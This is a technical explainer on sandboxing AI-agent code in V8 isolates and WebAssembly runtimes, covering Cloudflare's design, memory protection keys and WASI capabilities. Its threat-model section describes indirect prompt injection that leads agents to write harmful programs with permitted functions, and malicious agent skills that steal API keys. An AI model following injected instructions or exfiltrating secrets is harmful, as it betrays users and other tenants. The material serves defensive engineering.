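# Sandboxing Agent Code in Serverless and WebAssembly Runtimes

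## What does it mean to run agent code without an operating system?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. A surrounding program gives the model a task, carries out the actions the model outputs, and feeds the results back until the task is done. Many agents now act by writing code. Agent code is a program that the model writes during a task and a computer runs without a person reading it first. These programs tend to be short, and many run only once.

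Nobody has checked the agent's code, so it has to run in a sandbox, where it can access only what its task requires. The trusted program that runs the sandbox is called the host, and the untrusted code inside it is called the guest. On an ordinary server, the operating system enforces most of the sandbox's limits. Some platforms instead run the guest inside a JavaScript engine or a WebAssembly runtime, where it has no files, processes or shell and cannot call the operating system.

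### Why agents write programs

The older way for an agent to act is the tool call. The model outputs marked text that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding program pauses the model, runs the function, and returns the result to the model as further input. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic launched in November 2024, is an open standard for services that provide tools to agents. A service that follows it, called an MCP server, publishes a list of its tools with documentation that a model can read, so an agent can use the service even if the agent's developers had never heard of it.

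Tool calls use more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the number of tools grows. Most agents load every tool's description into the model's context window, the limited text it can consider at once, and each intermediate result passes through the model on its way to the next call. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of an agent that fetches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from one service and attaches it to a record in another. The transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens. A program can instead hold the transcript in a variable, pass it from one function to the other, and print a single line when it finishes.

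Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide hosting network, calls its version of this technique Code Mode. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai, introduced it in September 2025. The software reads an MCP server's tool list and turns it into an interface in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with type declarations. The model receives that interface and one tool, which runs code. When the model's program calls a function, the call leaves the sandbox and goes to the agent's supervising program, which forwards it to the right MCP server. Whatever the program prints goes back to the model. Varda and Pai suspect that models do better this way because their training data contains a lot of real code but only a small, contrived set of tool calls.

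In Cloudflare's *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta report that converting an MCP server into a TypeScript interface cut token use by 81%. They also report that a newer server exposes the whole Cloudflare API through two tools in under 1,000 tokens.

The 81% figure appears to come from an on-stage demonstration described in WorkOS's *Cloudflare* (2025). Two agents each created 31 calendar events. One made more than 30 separate tool calls, and the other wrote a program with a loop, which used 81% fewer tokens. For a single event, the program used 32% fewer. The tool-calling agent also put that event a year in the past because it had no way to look up the date, which the program got from JavaScript. Code saves more tokens when a task is repetitive, so the 81% is better read as a good case than as an average.

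The 1,000 tokens cover only the tool descriptions, before the agent has done any work. Carey describes the two tools in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same name. The model uses `search()` to run code over a machine-readable description of more than 2,500 API operations and get back the few that match, then uses `execute()` to run code that calls them. The searches use additional tokens. Carey says an equivalent server with ordinary tools would use 1.17 million tokens, more than the most advanced models could hold at the time, so the comparison is with a server nobody could have used.

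Tests from outside Cloudflare point the same way, with exceptions. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, built a mock world of 42 tools, fixed the analysis in advance and ran three open-weight models on 119 tasks:

| Model | Tokens per task, tool calls | Tokens per task, code | Success, tool calls | Success, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 4,362 | 85.7% | 99.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 16,779 | 5,112 | 86.6% | 89.1% |
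| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 7,553 | 36.1% | 55.5% |

Gemma's gain in success is small enough to be due to chance. The result also depends on hand-written notes, given to the models, that describe what each function returns. When Rai removed the notes, Gemma's score fell to 66% and Nemotron's to 16%, well below their scores with plain tool calls.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with tool calls in 14 commercial models on 309 function-calling problems. Code matched or beat tool calls in 11 of the models. The other three, all GPT models, scored 20 to 27 percentage points lower with code, mainly because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python could not parse. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested older GPT models and found that code used fewer tokens and took less time than tool calls,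 with similar quality. Code did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, where the program had to fix every branch in advance and could not adapt to intermediate results.

Rai and Patel and colleagues ran the generated programs as ordinary operating-system processes. The token savings therefore come from writing code, and an agent would get them in any sandbox. The main reason to use isolates and WebAssembly is that they start faster and use less memory than containers, so a platform can create a new sandbox for every snippet and then discard it.

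### What the kernel does for an ordinary program

A program makes a system call when it needs to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The call is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Linux has about 400 system calls. Kerrisk (2023, *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*) describes each one as a possible route of attack on the kernel and notes that most programs need only a small subset.

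On Linux, seccomp closes off the rest. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* describes how a process gives the kernel a small filter program that examines each incoming system call, starting with its number. Namespaces limit what a process can see. Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global resource that makes it appear to the processes inside that they have their own copy.

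A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces, and usually a seccomp filter and limits on memory and processor time. It shares the kernel with everything else on the machine. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that boots its own kernel, so an attacker who compromises that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which divides the hardware among virtual machines.

### What is missing, and what is still underneath

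These tools act on processes or whole machines, whereas a single process can contain many isolates. An isolate is one instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with its own heap (the memory where a program keeps its objects). JavaScript itself has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. The host, such as a browser or server, adds these abilities as functions, and without them the guest code can do little more than compute on the data it already has. According to Carey, Cloudflare's isolates have no file system or environment variables (the named settings where server programs often keep passwords), and requests to the outside fail unless the host enables them.

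WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a portable, low-level, typed instruction format. A Wasm program can access only its own memory, and it can affect anything outside itself only by calling functions that the host supplies. WASI, the WebAssembly System Interface, is a standard set of these functions for files, clocks, networking and similar services. A host may supply all of it, part of it or none.

Seccomp does not apply inside such a sandbox because the guest cannot install a filter and makes no system calls for a filter to examine.

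The engine still relies on the kernel, because it is part of an ordinary process that constantly makes system calls for memory, the time and network traffic. If the guest calls a host function to fetch a web page, the host decides whether to allow it and, if so, makes the system calls itself. The machine's operator can put the host process in a container or behind a seccomp filter.

A JavaScript engine such as V8 translates frequently used guest code into machine code, which runs in the same process as the host. The engine never generates a system call in that machine code, but if it did, the kernel would treat it like any other call from the process. A bug in the engine can break this guarantee and give the guest whatever rights the process has. This is a sandbox escape, a failure in which guest code reads, writes or runs something outside its sandbox. Varda and colleagues concede that security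 bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, so Cloudflare adds a second layer of sandboxing.

A system-call filter around the host process is too coarse to restrict guests individually. It must allow every call the host needs to make for any of its guests, and it can't reliably identify which guest a call is for. On Cloudflare's platform, a one-off isolate usually even runs on the same thread as the program that created it.

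### Capabilities and ambient authority

The host functions therefore have to implement the finer decisions, and two terms from computer security help describe them. Ambient authority means the rights a program has because of the account or process it runs in. For example, a script that a user starts from a terminal can read all of that user's files, even though nobody gave it those files explicitly. A capability is a reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it, and code without the reference cannot use the resource.

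On most platforms, Varda and Pai write, a program reaches a private service through general network access plus an API key, a secret string that it sends with its requests. A faulty or malicious program could send that key anywhere. Code Mode disables the general network functions and gives the guest an object, which Cloudflare calls a binding, that stands for one MCP server. The supervising program keeps the key and adds it to each request after the request has left the sandbox, so the guest can use the service without holding it.

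### Three arrangements

On a serverless isolate platform, a company such as Cloudflare operates the machines, the kernel and the engine, while its customers supply only code. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers*, the documentation of the product behind Code Mode, describes how a customer's program creates more isolates for code that arrives at run time. The customer chooses each isolate's bindings, network access and resource limits. Trust in the host is therefore split between the platform, which is responsible for the engine and the kernel, and the customer, which is responsible for what it gives the guest. Customers cannot install a stricter seccomp filter because they do not control the kernel.

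Developers install a standalone WebAssembly runtime, such as Wasmtime, on their own servers or embed it in their own products. They choose the host functions, and since they usually control the machine too, they can put the runtime in a container. WebAssembly is normally the output of a compiler, though, and models mostly write in languages such as Python and JavaScript, so the agent's program must either be compiled first or run in an interpreter that is itself a WebAssembly program.

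Ordinary applications often embed an interpreter compiled to WebAssembly as a library, which is common enough to treat as a separate arrangement. A well-known example is Pyodide, a version of the standard Python interpreter for WebAssembly. To the WebAssembly runtime, the interpreter is the guest program and the agent's Python is data that it reads. No platform company provides the host, which is the application's own process and contains the application's secrets, files and connections. The strength of the sandbox depends on which of the application's functions the interpreter can reach.

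The arrangements partly overlap, since Cloudflare's isolates can also run Python and WebAssembly. Varda and colleagues still recommend JavaScript for short snippets because it loads and runs much faster.

### The threat model

The mildest danger is that a model may by mistake write code that loops forever, fills the memory, or deletes the wrong records through a function it was allowed to call. Runaway code threatens the application and other tenants, who are customers or users whose code shares the machine. A wrong but permitted call damages an outside service such as a database, and isolating the guest code doesn't prevent this. Code that is faulty but not malicious is very unlikely to escape the sandbox through a flaw in the engine.

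Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that causes the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Felendler and colleagues describe the indirect form, in which the instructions sit in a document, web page or tool output that the agent reads later, so the attacker never interacts with the model directly. They treat everything that reaches the agent as potentially hostile, including error messages, and trust the sandbox only as far as its isolation holds. Several of their test attacks succeeded without escaping the sandbox, because the agent wrote harmful programs using functions it was allowed to call. The main targets of such programs are therefore the services and data to which the guest has capabilities, and any secrets the application has left within its reach. If the guest also has egress (outgoing network access), the program can send out what it finds.

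Attackers can also plant code where agents will pick it up. *SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) examines a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills, which are reusable packages of instructions or code for agents, in a major marketplace. The skills stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials, the kinds of things code can reach when it has ambient authority on a user's computer.

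A hostile tenant doesn't need to trick a model, because anyone with an account on a serverless platform can upload their own code, study how the sandbox responds and try again. Users of an application that runs agent code for them have nearly the same power because, as Varda and colleagues observe, a malicious user can easily prompt the model to write the code they want. This attacker mainly threatens other tenants, whose data may be in the same process, but code that escapes the sandbox can also threaten the host application or the platform itself. An interpreter inside a single-user application has no other tenants to protect, but the code it runs operates alongside the application's own secrets.

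## How does a JavaScript isolate keep code apart inside one process?

Cloudflare Workers, which Code Mode runs on, is the best-documented service that runs customers' code in isolates. Cloudflare calls each customer's program a Worker. Agent code runs as a Dynamic Worker, which has the same isolation as any other Worker. A single process can hold thousands of isolates belonging to different tenants. The kernel does not separate these isolates from each other, so Cloudflare must separate them by other means.

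### One request from start to finish

A request from a browser first reaches a separate program called an inbound proxy. According to Cloudflare's *Security model*, the proxy decrypts the connection, uses the web address to determine which Worker should handle it, and passes the request to a runtime process over a UNIX domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. The runtime process contains V8 and the isolates. It never holds the keys that encrypt web traffic, so an attacker who took control of it could not steal them.

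The runtime process cannot read the disk, so if a Worker is not yet loaded, it gets the code from the supervisor, a process outside the sandbox that fetches code and configuration. With each request for a new Worker, the runtime process receives an encryption key for that Worker's code and secrets, which it must present to the supervisor. The key is a capability for that Worker's code, since the runtime process cannot list the Workers that exist or load one whose key it has not received.

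The Worker then runs in its isolate. If it fetches a web page, the runtime process sends the request over a UNIX domain socket to an outbound proxy. The proxy checks that the destination is a public internet service or the customer's own web server, which keeps Workers away from Cloudflare's internal services. It then adds a header that identifies the Worker, so that Cloudflare can trace abuse, and forwards the request towards the internet.

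These checks protect Cloudflare more than they protect the customer. The proxy has no information about what an agent's task requires, so agent code can send data to any public address unless the customer has restricted its outbound traffic.

### Why thousands of tenants share a process

Cloudflare runs many tenants in one process to save memory and processor time, although it would be simpler to give each tenant a process and let the kernel separate them. It runs every Worker in all its locations, some of which have room for only a few machines. Each machine therefore has to hold thousands of active tenants, which leaves a couple of megabytes for each. Many Workers handle an event in a fraction of a millisecond and then sit idle, so a single core may switch between thousands of tenants every second. Switching between processes takes much more work than switching between isolates.

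Varda, in *Massive Multitenancy with V8 Isolates*, a talk from when the network had 165 locations, compared virtual machines and containers with what Cloudflare needed:

| | Virtual machine | Container | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the application's code | 10 GB | 100 MB | under 1 MB |
| Memory before the application does any work | 1 GB | 100 MB | under 5 MB |
| Start-up time | 10 s | 500 ms | under 5 ms |

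These are round numbers, and the virtual machine column is out of date for microVMs, some of which now start in under a second. The network has since grown to more than 330 locations, so there is still pressure to keep each tenant small.

Cloudflare says that with strict process isolation, CPU use "can easily be 10x" that of a shared process. The estimate dates from at least 2020, when it appeared in Cloudflare's *Mitigating Spectre and Other Security Threats*, and Cloudflare gives no benchmark for it. It also depends on the workload, since a platform with a few tenants running long jobs would switch between them rarely and use much less extra CPU time for separate processes. Agent snippets are closer to Cloudflare's case, because most of them are short and run only once.

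### How V8 separates the heaps

JavaScript has no way to express a memory address, so a program can reach an object only by following references from objects it already has. No reference leads from one isolate's heap into another's, which is enough to keep two tenants apart as long as V8 works correctly.

The processor doesn't normally enforce this separation. All the heaps are in the same address space, and machine code running in the process can usually read any of them. A mistake in V8's translation of guest code can let the guest read or write past the end of an array. *The V8 Sandbox* explains that such mistakes are usually logic errors. For example, the compiler may remove a bounds check, which tests whether an array index is valid, because it wrongly concludes the check is redundant. Rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust wouldn't prevent this, because Rust would check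 V8's own code but not the machine code V8 generates. Removing V8's compilers as well could work, but it would make demanding programs run 1.5 to 10 times slower, or worse.

The V8 team therefore assumes that attackers will sometimes corrupt the heap, and tries to stop the damage from spreading. Its defence is the V8 sandbox, a region of memory that contains the heap and has no raw pointers in it. A pointer is a stored memory address. On a 64-bit machine a raw pointer can refer to any location in the process, so an attacker who overwrites one can redirect the program to other tenants' data or to the host's. Inside the V8 sandbox, V8 stores an offset instead, which is a distance from a fixed starting address called the base:

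address = base + offset

Corry and Gupta's *Safe in the sandbox* describes Cloudflare's version, where a JavaScript object has a 32-bit offset, so its address is always within 4 GiB (2³² bytes) of the base. An attacker who overwrites the offset can only make it point elsewhere in the same 4 GiB. Buffers, which typically hold a program's input and output data, can also use the next 4 GiB, and V8 refers to them with 33-bit offsets. The whole V8 sandbox is therefore 8 GiB, most of which is reserved address space with no physical memory behind it.

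Some objects, including those that belong to the host, have to stay outside the sandbox. V8 keeps their addresses in a table that is also outside the sandbox, and the heap holds only each object's position in that table. An attacker who changes a position can select only an entry that V8 has already put in the table. The V8 team measured a slowdown of about 1% or less on typical browser workloads.

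Cloudflare could not use this design as it stood, because V8 originally placed all the isolates of a process in one sandbox, which limited their combined heaps to 4 GiB. Snell (2025) writes in *Isolate groups without pointer compression?* that this limit was unacceptable to Cloudflare, which creates thousands of isolates in one process. A shared sandbox would also have done little to protect tenants from each other, since a corrupted offset could point into another tenant's heap.

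Cloudflare hired the software company Igalia to add isolate groups to V8. A process can now contain several sandboxes, one for each group (Igalia, 2025). Cloudflare puts a single isolate in each group, so a corrupted offset can reach only the attacker's own data.

The V8 sandbox has bugs of its own. Code outside the sandbox may read numbers stored inside, where an attacker can change them. If that code uses a corrupted count as an array index without checking it, the attacker can cause a write outside the sandbox. According to the V8 team, nearly all the flaws found in the sandbox by the time of Chrome 123 were simple memory errors like this one, which existing tools can prevent or mitigate. The team hopes the sandbox will eventually be easier to defend than the rest of V8.

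The V8 sandbox is designed to stop an attacker from writing to memory outside it, but not from reading that memory. The V8 project's readme file assumes that an attacker can do so, for example through side channels in the processor. This matters less in Chrome, which also separates websites into different processes. In a process shared by thousands of customers, an attacker who can read the whole address space can steal other customers' secrets.

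### Memory protection keys

Cloudflare adds a hardware check. Modern processors can label regions of memory with a small number, called a memory protection key, and let each thread access only regions with certain keys. Cloudflare modified V8 to put a key on each isolate's heap. If guest code touches a heap with a different key, the processor raises an error, and Cloudflare stops the program and investigates.

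There are far fewer keys than isolates. Corry and Gupta say that an x64 processor offers up to 15 keys, and that V8 uses a few of them for other purposes, leaving about 12. In the scheme they describe first, each isolate gets a key at random. Another isolate has the same key as the attacker's with probability 1/12, or about 8.3%, so the processor stops a stray read of another isolate's heap with probability 11/12, or about 92%.

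The 92% figure applies to a single attempt. In a process with 1,200 isolates, about 100 would share the attacker's key, and an attacker who didn't care whose data they got would need to reach only one of them. An attacker who could keep retrying with newly assigned keys would succeed on about the twelfth attempt on average. Each of the roughly 11 earlier failures would alert Cloudflare, so the keys are more useful for detecting an attack than the 92% alone suggests.

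Cloudflare has since replaced random assignment with strict rotation, which gives full protection against one common kind of attack. Suppose an attacker can change anything inside their own V8 sandbox, including the recorded length of an array and the index used to access it. Array elements can be 8 bytes long and an index can have 32 bits, so the access can land up to

2³² × 8 bytes = 32 GiB

outside the sandbox. V8 normally surrounds a sandbox with 32 GiB guard regions, which are stretches of address space with no memory behind them, so that any access to them fails.

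Cloudflare doesn't have enough address space to put guard regions between all its sandboxes. A Linux process on most of its machines has 128 TiB, enough for at most 16,384 sandboxes of 8 GiB each. Adding a 32 GiB guard region for each sandbox, even one shared with its neighbour, would reduce the maximum to about 3,300. Cloudflare instead packs the sandboxes together and assigns the keys in a fixed order. With 12 keys in rotation, the next sandbox with the same key is 88 GiB away, well beyond the 32 GiB an attacker can reach. Any access outside the sandbox but within that range hits memory with a different key and fails.

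Rotation doesn't give the same guarantee against an attacker who can read arbitrary addresses, because about one in 12 of the other isolates still shares the attacker's key. The keys don't protect against an attacker who can run their own machine code, which Corry and Gupta acknowledge could turn the keys off.

### The outer sandbox

Cloudflare gives the runtime process minimal rights in case an attacker manages to run machine code there. It uses namespaces and seccomp to put what it calls a layer 2 sandbox around the whole process. The process has an empty filesystem, and the seccomp filter blocks every system call that deals with files. The process also has no network access and can communicate only over UNIX domain sockets with programs on the same machine, such as the supervisor and the proxies.

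Container software usually can't be this strict because it applies the restrictions before starting the guest program from a file on disk, so they have to allow some file access. Cloudflare starts the runtime, waits until it has loaded everything it needs from disk, applies the restrictions, and only then loads guest code. The guest code is JavaScript or WebAssembly that arrives through the supervisor, so the kernel never has to open a file to run it.

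The filter still has to allow the system calls that V8 uses to manage memory. Corry and Gupta mention two of them, `mmap` and `mprotect`, which Cloudflare uses to pack the sandboxes together. An attacker could try to exploit a kernel bug through the allowed calls, but blocking all file-related calls puts a large part of the kernel out of reach.

The outer sandbox protects the machine and Cloudflare's network, but not the other tenants in the process, whose code and secrets are in memory that the attacker now controls. The supervisor limits what else the attacker can steal, because the process can load only Workers whose keys it has received.

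### Cordons and private processes

To reduce the harm from such an attack, Cloudflare controls which tenants share a process. Each machine runs several copies of the runtime, called cordons, and Cloudflare assigns Workers to them based on how much it trusts the customer. Free-plan customers, for example, never share a process with enterprise customers. An attacker who opens a free account and breaks out of V8 would therefore find only other low-trust tenants in the process. Varda and colleagues say that Cloudflare now adjusts cordons dynamically, based on each tenant's assessed risk.

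A customer's plan is a weaker guide to how trustworthy its code is when an agent writes that code. A Dynamic Worker usually shares a thread with the Worker that created it, and therefore the same process and cordon. If an enterprise customer offers an agent to the public, a user could prompt it to write hostile code, which may then run among enterprise tenants. Cloudflare's systems scan code for malicious patterns and can block it or add further sandboxing, but such scans are more likely to catch known attacks than new ones.

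Some Workers run in a private process, and Cloudflare can move a Worker to one at almost any time. It does this when a developer attaches a debugger, because browsers have traditionally let only their own user operate V8's debugging interface, and the interface has had less security testing than the rest of V8. Cloudflare also moves Workers whose behaviour suggests an attack through the processor's side channels. It describes heavy CPU use as another good reason for a private process, because a Worker that computes for a long time switches less often, which makes the overhead proportionally smaller.

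### Files and sockets in today's Workers

Cloudflare's security page is out of date where it says that Workers have no access to files and can communicate with the outside only over HTTP. That passage comes from the 2020 post.

In August 2025 Cloudflare added the file functions of Node.js, the most widely used system for running JavaScript on servers. Cloudflare's *fs* describes a virtual filesystem that exists only in memory and starts with three directories:

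- `/bundle` contains the Worker's own modules, which it can read but not change.
- `/tmp` is writable, and each request gets its own copy, which disappears afterwards.
- `/dev` contains a few standard devices, such as a source of random bytes.

Temporary files count towards the Worker's memory limit. Node.js support is on by default for Workers configured for the platform's behaviour as of 4 August 2026 or later.

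In 2020 Cloudflare had suggested instead giving each Worker a private directory on a real disk, with the supervisor handling every access. The in-memory version needs neither a disk nor the kernel's file functions, so the outer sandbox can keep blocking those functions. It also prevents agent code from leaving files behind for the next request.

Workers have gained more network access over time. Cloudflare's *TCP sockets* documents `connect()`, a function that opens an outgoing TCP connection, the type that most database and email protocols use. Cloudflare refuses connections to its own addresses, the local machine and private networks, and by default to port 25, which mail servers use to exchange email. Since June 2026 a Worker can open TCP connections to a private network, but only through a binding for that network, as Cloudflare's *TCP connections via connect() over VPC Networks* (2026)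 explains. A customer who wants to control an agent's outgoing traffic therefore has to consider raw TCP connections as well as HTTP requests.

Workers can now also accept incoming TCP connections. Witek and Rubini, in *Cloudflare Workers and Containers now support inbound TCP connections and gRPC*, describe how Spectrum, Cloudflare's proxy for non-HTTP traffic, receives the connection and passes it to the Worker. A separate proxy therefore still sits between the internet and the runtime process. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Workers Accept Inbound TCP, with gRPC the First Protocol on Top* (2026) notes that the feature is in private beta, although Cloudflare's social media posts presented gRPC support, which relies on these connections, as already available.

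### Other isolate platforms

Deno and Vercel, two companies that also built hosting services around isolates, have since moved towards ordinary server environments.

Deno makes a JavaScript runtime that also uses V8. Its hosting service, Deno Deploy, used to run each deployment in its own isolate and its own process, according to Deno's description at the time. It therefore relied on the kernel for separation, whereas Cloudflare relies mainly on V8. Today, according to Deno's *Runtime*, applications run in an isolated Linux environment where they can use files, start other programs and load native code. Deno's permission settings can restrict a program's access to files and the network, but Deno Deploy grants every application all permissions, so the protection has to come from the Linux environment around the runtime. For untrusted code, Deno offers a separate product, Deno Sandbox, which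 it describes as a Linux microVM that boots in under a second.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, offered a similar service called Edge Functions. In *Edge Functions*, Vercel now advises developers not to use the service for new projects and recommends functions that run on Node.js and can access files. The edge runtime, a restricted JavaScript environment, still works, but Vercel runs it on the same infrastructure as its other functions. In *Edge Runtime*, Vercel recommends switching to Node.js for better performance and reliability. Next.js, Vercel's framework for building websites, also marks the edge setting as deprecated.

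## How does WebAssembly confine a program?

Every function and variable in WebAssembly has a fixed type written in the program file. The engine can therefore check the whole program before running it, which leaves only a few simple checks to do while it runs. A JavaScript variable, by contrast, can hold any type of value, so V8's compilers have to predict the types, and a wrong prediction can lead to the memory errors that the V8 sandbox tries to contain.

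### What the engine checks first

A WebAssembly program comes as a module, a file similar to an executable. *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025), from the team behind Firefox's SpiderMonkey engine, lists a module's main contents: the program's code, the data to copy into memory at startup, and the amount of memory the program needs. A module also lists each function's type, which is the number and types of the values it takes and returns. The module's imports are a separate list of functions that the host must supply.

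Before running the module, the engine validates it. It goes through the code once and tracks the types of value that each instruction takes and leaves behind. For example, the instruction that stores an 8-byte integer takes a 64-bit integer and a 32-bit address. If the code before it would leave a floating-point number in place of the address, the engine rejects the whole module. It also rejects code that refers to a function or variable that doesn't exist. A valid module can still do harm, such as deleting every record it can reach.

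Validation also checks the program's jumps. Ordinary machine code can jump to any address, including the middle of a function. A WebAssembly branch can only go to the start or end of an enclosing block in the same function, and a direct call identifies a function by its number in the module's list. According to WebAssembly's *Security*, the standard's description of its security model, the guest cannot read or change its compiled code while it runs.

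C programs often choose which function to call at run time by storing its address in a variable. In WebAssembly, the variable holds a position in a table of functions instead. Before making such a call, the engine checks that the position is within the table and that the function there has the type the caller expects. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (2026), a paper on WebAssembly in aircraft software, points out that linear memory can hold numbers but not function references. A guest that overwrites its own memory can therefore redirect such a call to a different function in the table, but not to one outside it.

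When an ordinary program calls a function, it usually stores the return address (where execution should continue afterwards) in memory next to its data. An attacker who writes past the end of a buffer can replace that address and take control of the program. A WebAssembly runtime keeps return addresses outside linear memory, so no guest instruction can overwrite them.

If a run-time check fails, the guest traps, which means the engine stops it and returns control to the host. Division by zero, too many nested calls, and access beyond the end of linear memory also cause traps.

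### One memory access in numbers

Linear memory grows in pages of 64 KiB. A memory of one page has 65,536 bytes, numbered from 0 to 65,535. Most instructions that read or write it combine two numbers, a 32-bit address that the program computes and a constant offset that the compiler wrote into the instruction:

position = address + offset

The offset is useful for structured data, where the address gives the start of a record and the offset gives the distance to one field. Suppose an instruction reads four bytes with an offset of 16. If the address is 65,516, the read starts at position 65,532 and covers the last four bytes of the page. If the address is 65,520, the read would start at 65,536, just past the end, so the instruction must trap.

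The standard requires the engine to use the full sum of the address and the offset, without letting it wrap around. If the address is 4,294,967,280 and the offset is 32, the sum is 4,294,967,312, which is too large for 32 bits. A 32-bit addition would wrap around to 16, a valid position unrelated to the one the program specified.

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to compare the address with the memory's size before every access. SpiderMonkey's example machine code loads the size, compares it with the address, and jumps to either the access or a trap. These extra instructions take time and make the code larger.

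On a 64-bit machine, the engine can usually leave them out. The largest address and the largest offset are both 2³² − 1, so the highest possible position is

(2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2

which is two bytes short of 8 GiB. The engine reserves 8 GiB of address space for the guest and makes only the first 64 KiB accessible. An access that starts anywhere else in the range lands on a guard page, which has no memory behind it. The processor raises a fault, the kernel reports the fault to the host process, and the runtime turns it into a trap. The kernel therefore has a part in confining the guest, even though the guest never makes a system call.

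Engines can reserve less than 8 GiB of address space per guest because large constant offsets are rare. According to Wasmtime's tuning guide, a 4 GiB reservation covers every address, and the guard after it must be at least as large as the offset to avoid explicit checks. A 4 GiB guard removes these checks for all offsets, but a 32 MiB guard gives almost the same benefit. SpiderMonkey uses a guard of 32 MiB plus 64 KiB, with explicit checks for larger offsets. The smaller guard lets nearly twice as many guests fit into one process's address space.

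The method doesn't work for 64-bit memories, which browsers began to support in January 2025. A 64-bit address can refer to any location in the host process, and no reservation could cover them all. Engines therefore go back to explicit bounds checks, as Döllerer and Engelke (2024) and *Cage* (2024) describe. The SpiderMonkey team reports a slowdown of between 10% and more than 100%, depending on the program. It advises developers to use 64-bit memory only if they need more than 4 GiB, and short agent programs seldom need that much.

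### Where the guarantee depends on the runtime

These properties hold only if the runtime implements them correctly, as Wasmtime developer fitzgen (2022) stresses in *Security and Correctness in Wasmtime*. Wasmtime's *bounds_checks.rs*, the source file that turns WebAssembly memory accesses into native ones, opens with a warning that the code is very subtle and critical to the sandbox. A compiler bug there could let a guest read or write the host's memory.

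Wasmtime's *Security* describes several defences against such bugs. By default, Wasmtime puts another 2 GB guard region in front of each linear memory. No correct program can reach it, but it protects against a compiler bug that treats a 32-bit offset as a signed number. Large offsets would then become negative and point up to 2 GiB before the start of the memory, where the guard would catch them. Where possible, Wasmtime also clears a guest's memory after the guest finishes, so that on a platform that runs one snippet after another, another bug is less likely to expose old data to the next guest.

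Wasmtime also filters guest output that goes directly to a terminal. Some terminals treat special character sequences as commands, which can write files or insert text as if the user had typed it, so Wasmtime replaces these sequences with harmless text. This protects a developer who tests agent code on a laptop, but an application that captures the output and displays it later has to do its own filtering.

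### What a guest can do to itself

The bounds checks protect everything outside linear memory, but the engine has no record of where each object inside that memory begins and ends. A C program that writes past the end of an array can therefore overwrite the variable next to it, and the engine does not trap as long as the write stays within linear memory.

In some respects the guest's own data is less safe than in an ordinary program. Compilers keep simple variables outside linear memory, but they put larger structures, and variables whose address the program uses, on a second stack inside it. *Fuzzm* (2021) notes that no guard pages separate this stack from the program's other data and that the program can't make any of linear memory read-only. Operating systems load ordinary programs at random addresses to make attacks harder, but linear memory has no equivalent, according to *Securing Stack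 Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024).

An attacker can misuse functions that a WebAssembly program already has, even though they cannot inject new machine code. The WebAssembly project acknowledges this in the same document where it says that the ban on injected code makes the usual protections against stack overflows unnecessary. Suppose a program stores the number 7, the table position of a function that formats text, and position 12 holds a function of the same type that deletes a record. An attacker who changes the 7 to 12 makes the program delete the record without failing the type check or leaving the sandbox.

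This weakness matters when the guest is a Python interpreter written in C. A bug in the interpreter could let a script take control of it and call any host function the interpreter's module imports, including functions the developer had hidden from Python code. Removing a dangerous function from the module's imports therefore protects the host better than removing it from the scripting language.

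### Files through WASI

WASI's file functions work on directories that the host opens in advance. For instance, the host might open `/srv/jobs/42` and give the guest a handle to it, which is an example of a capability. The guest can open `data/input.csv` relative to that handle. It has no function that takes a path from the root of the disk, so it cannot refer to `/etc/passwd`.

Programs that expect ordinary paths can still work, because the library that a compiler adds to a C program keeps a list of the opened directories and converts each path into a handle and a relative path.

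The runtime still has to stop a relative path from leaving the directory, for example through `..` or a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Wasmtime's developers promise that a guest can reach only the files and directories it has received, but not every WASI implementation offers this protection. uvwasi, a library that provides WASI in Node.js, comes with a warning that it lacks the full file-system protection of some other runtimes and that developers should not rely on it to run untrusted code.

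### Components and typed interfaces

Functions in a core module exchange mostly numbers. To pass text to the host, the guest writes it into linear memory and passes its position and length. Both sides must agree on how to encode the text. The host must also check that the whole range is inside the guest's memory, and a mistake in this check could expose the host.

The component model standardises this exchange. *WASI 0.2.1*, from the Bytecode Alliance, a non-profit that develops much of this software, describes a component as a container format and type system around core WebAssembly. Developers define interfaces with types such as text, lists and records, and tools generate the code that converts the values. The HTTP interface, for instance, has a function that takes a request and returns either a response or an error code.

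A world is a list of the interfaces that a component imports and exports. The host can inspect the list before running the component. If the world has no network interface, nothing in the component can open a connection.

Components can also separate a program from its libraries. Spin, an open-source framework for server applications made of WebAssembly components, has used this separation since version 4.0 to limit what each library can do. The Spin Project's *Announcing Spin v4.0* (2026) gives the example of an application that can contact Amazon's S3 storage service and use a private data cache. The developer lets the S3 library inherit network access but not access to the cache. A library inherits nothing by default, and its attempts to use capabilities it has not inherited return errors.

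The component model is newer than core WebAssembly. Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* describes a stable, formally specified version 1.0 as the next big milestone. Wasmtime's *Wasm Proposals* shows that Wasmtime enables components by default, but random testing covers them less thoroughly than core modules.

### Which version of WASI is current

The current version is WASI 0.3, according to WASI.dev's *Releases*. Three versions are in use:

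| Version | Status | Main features | Runtime support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Legacy | Functions for plain modules, modelled on traditional operating systems | The widest |
| 0.2 (January 2024) | Stable, superseded | Components and typed interfaces | Wasmtime and jco; WAMR and WasmEdge to varying degrees |
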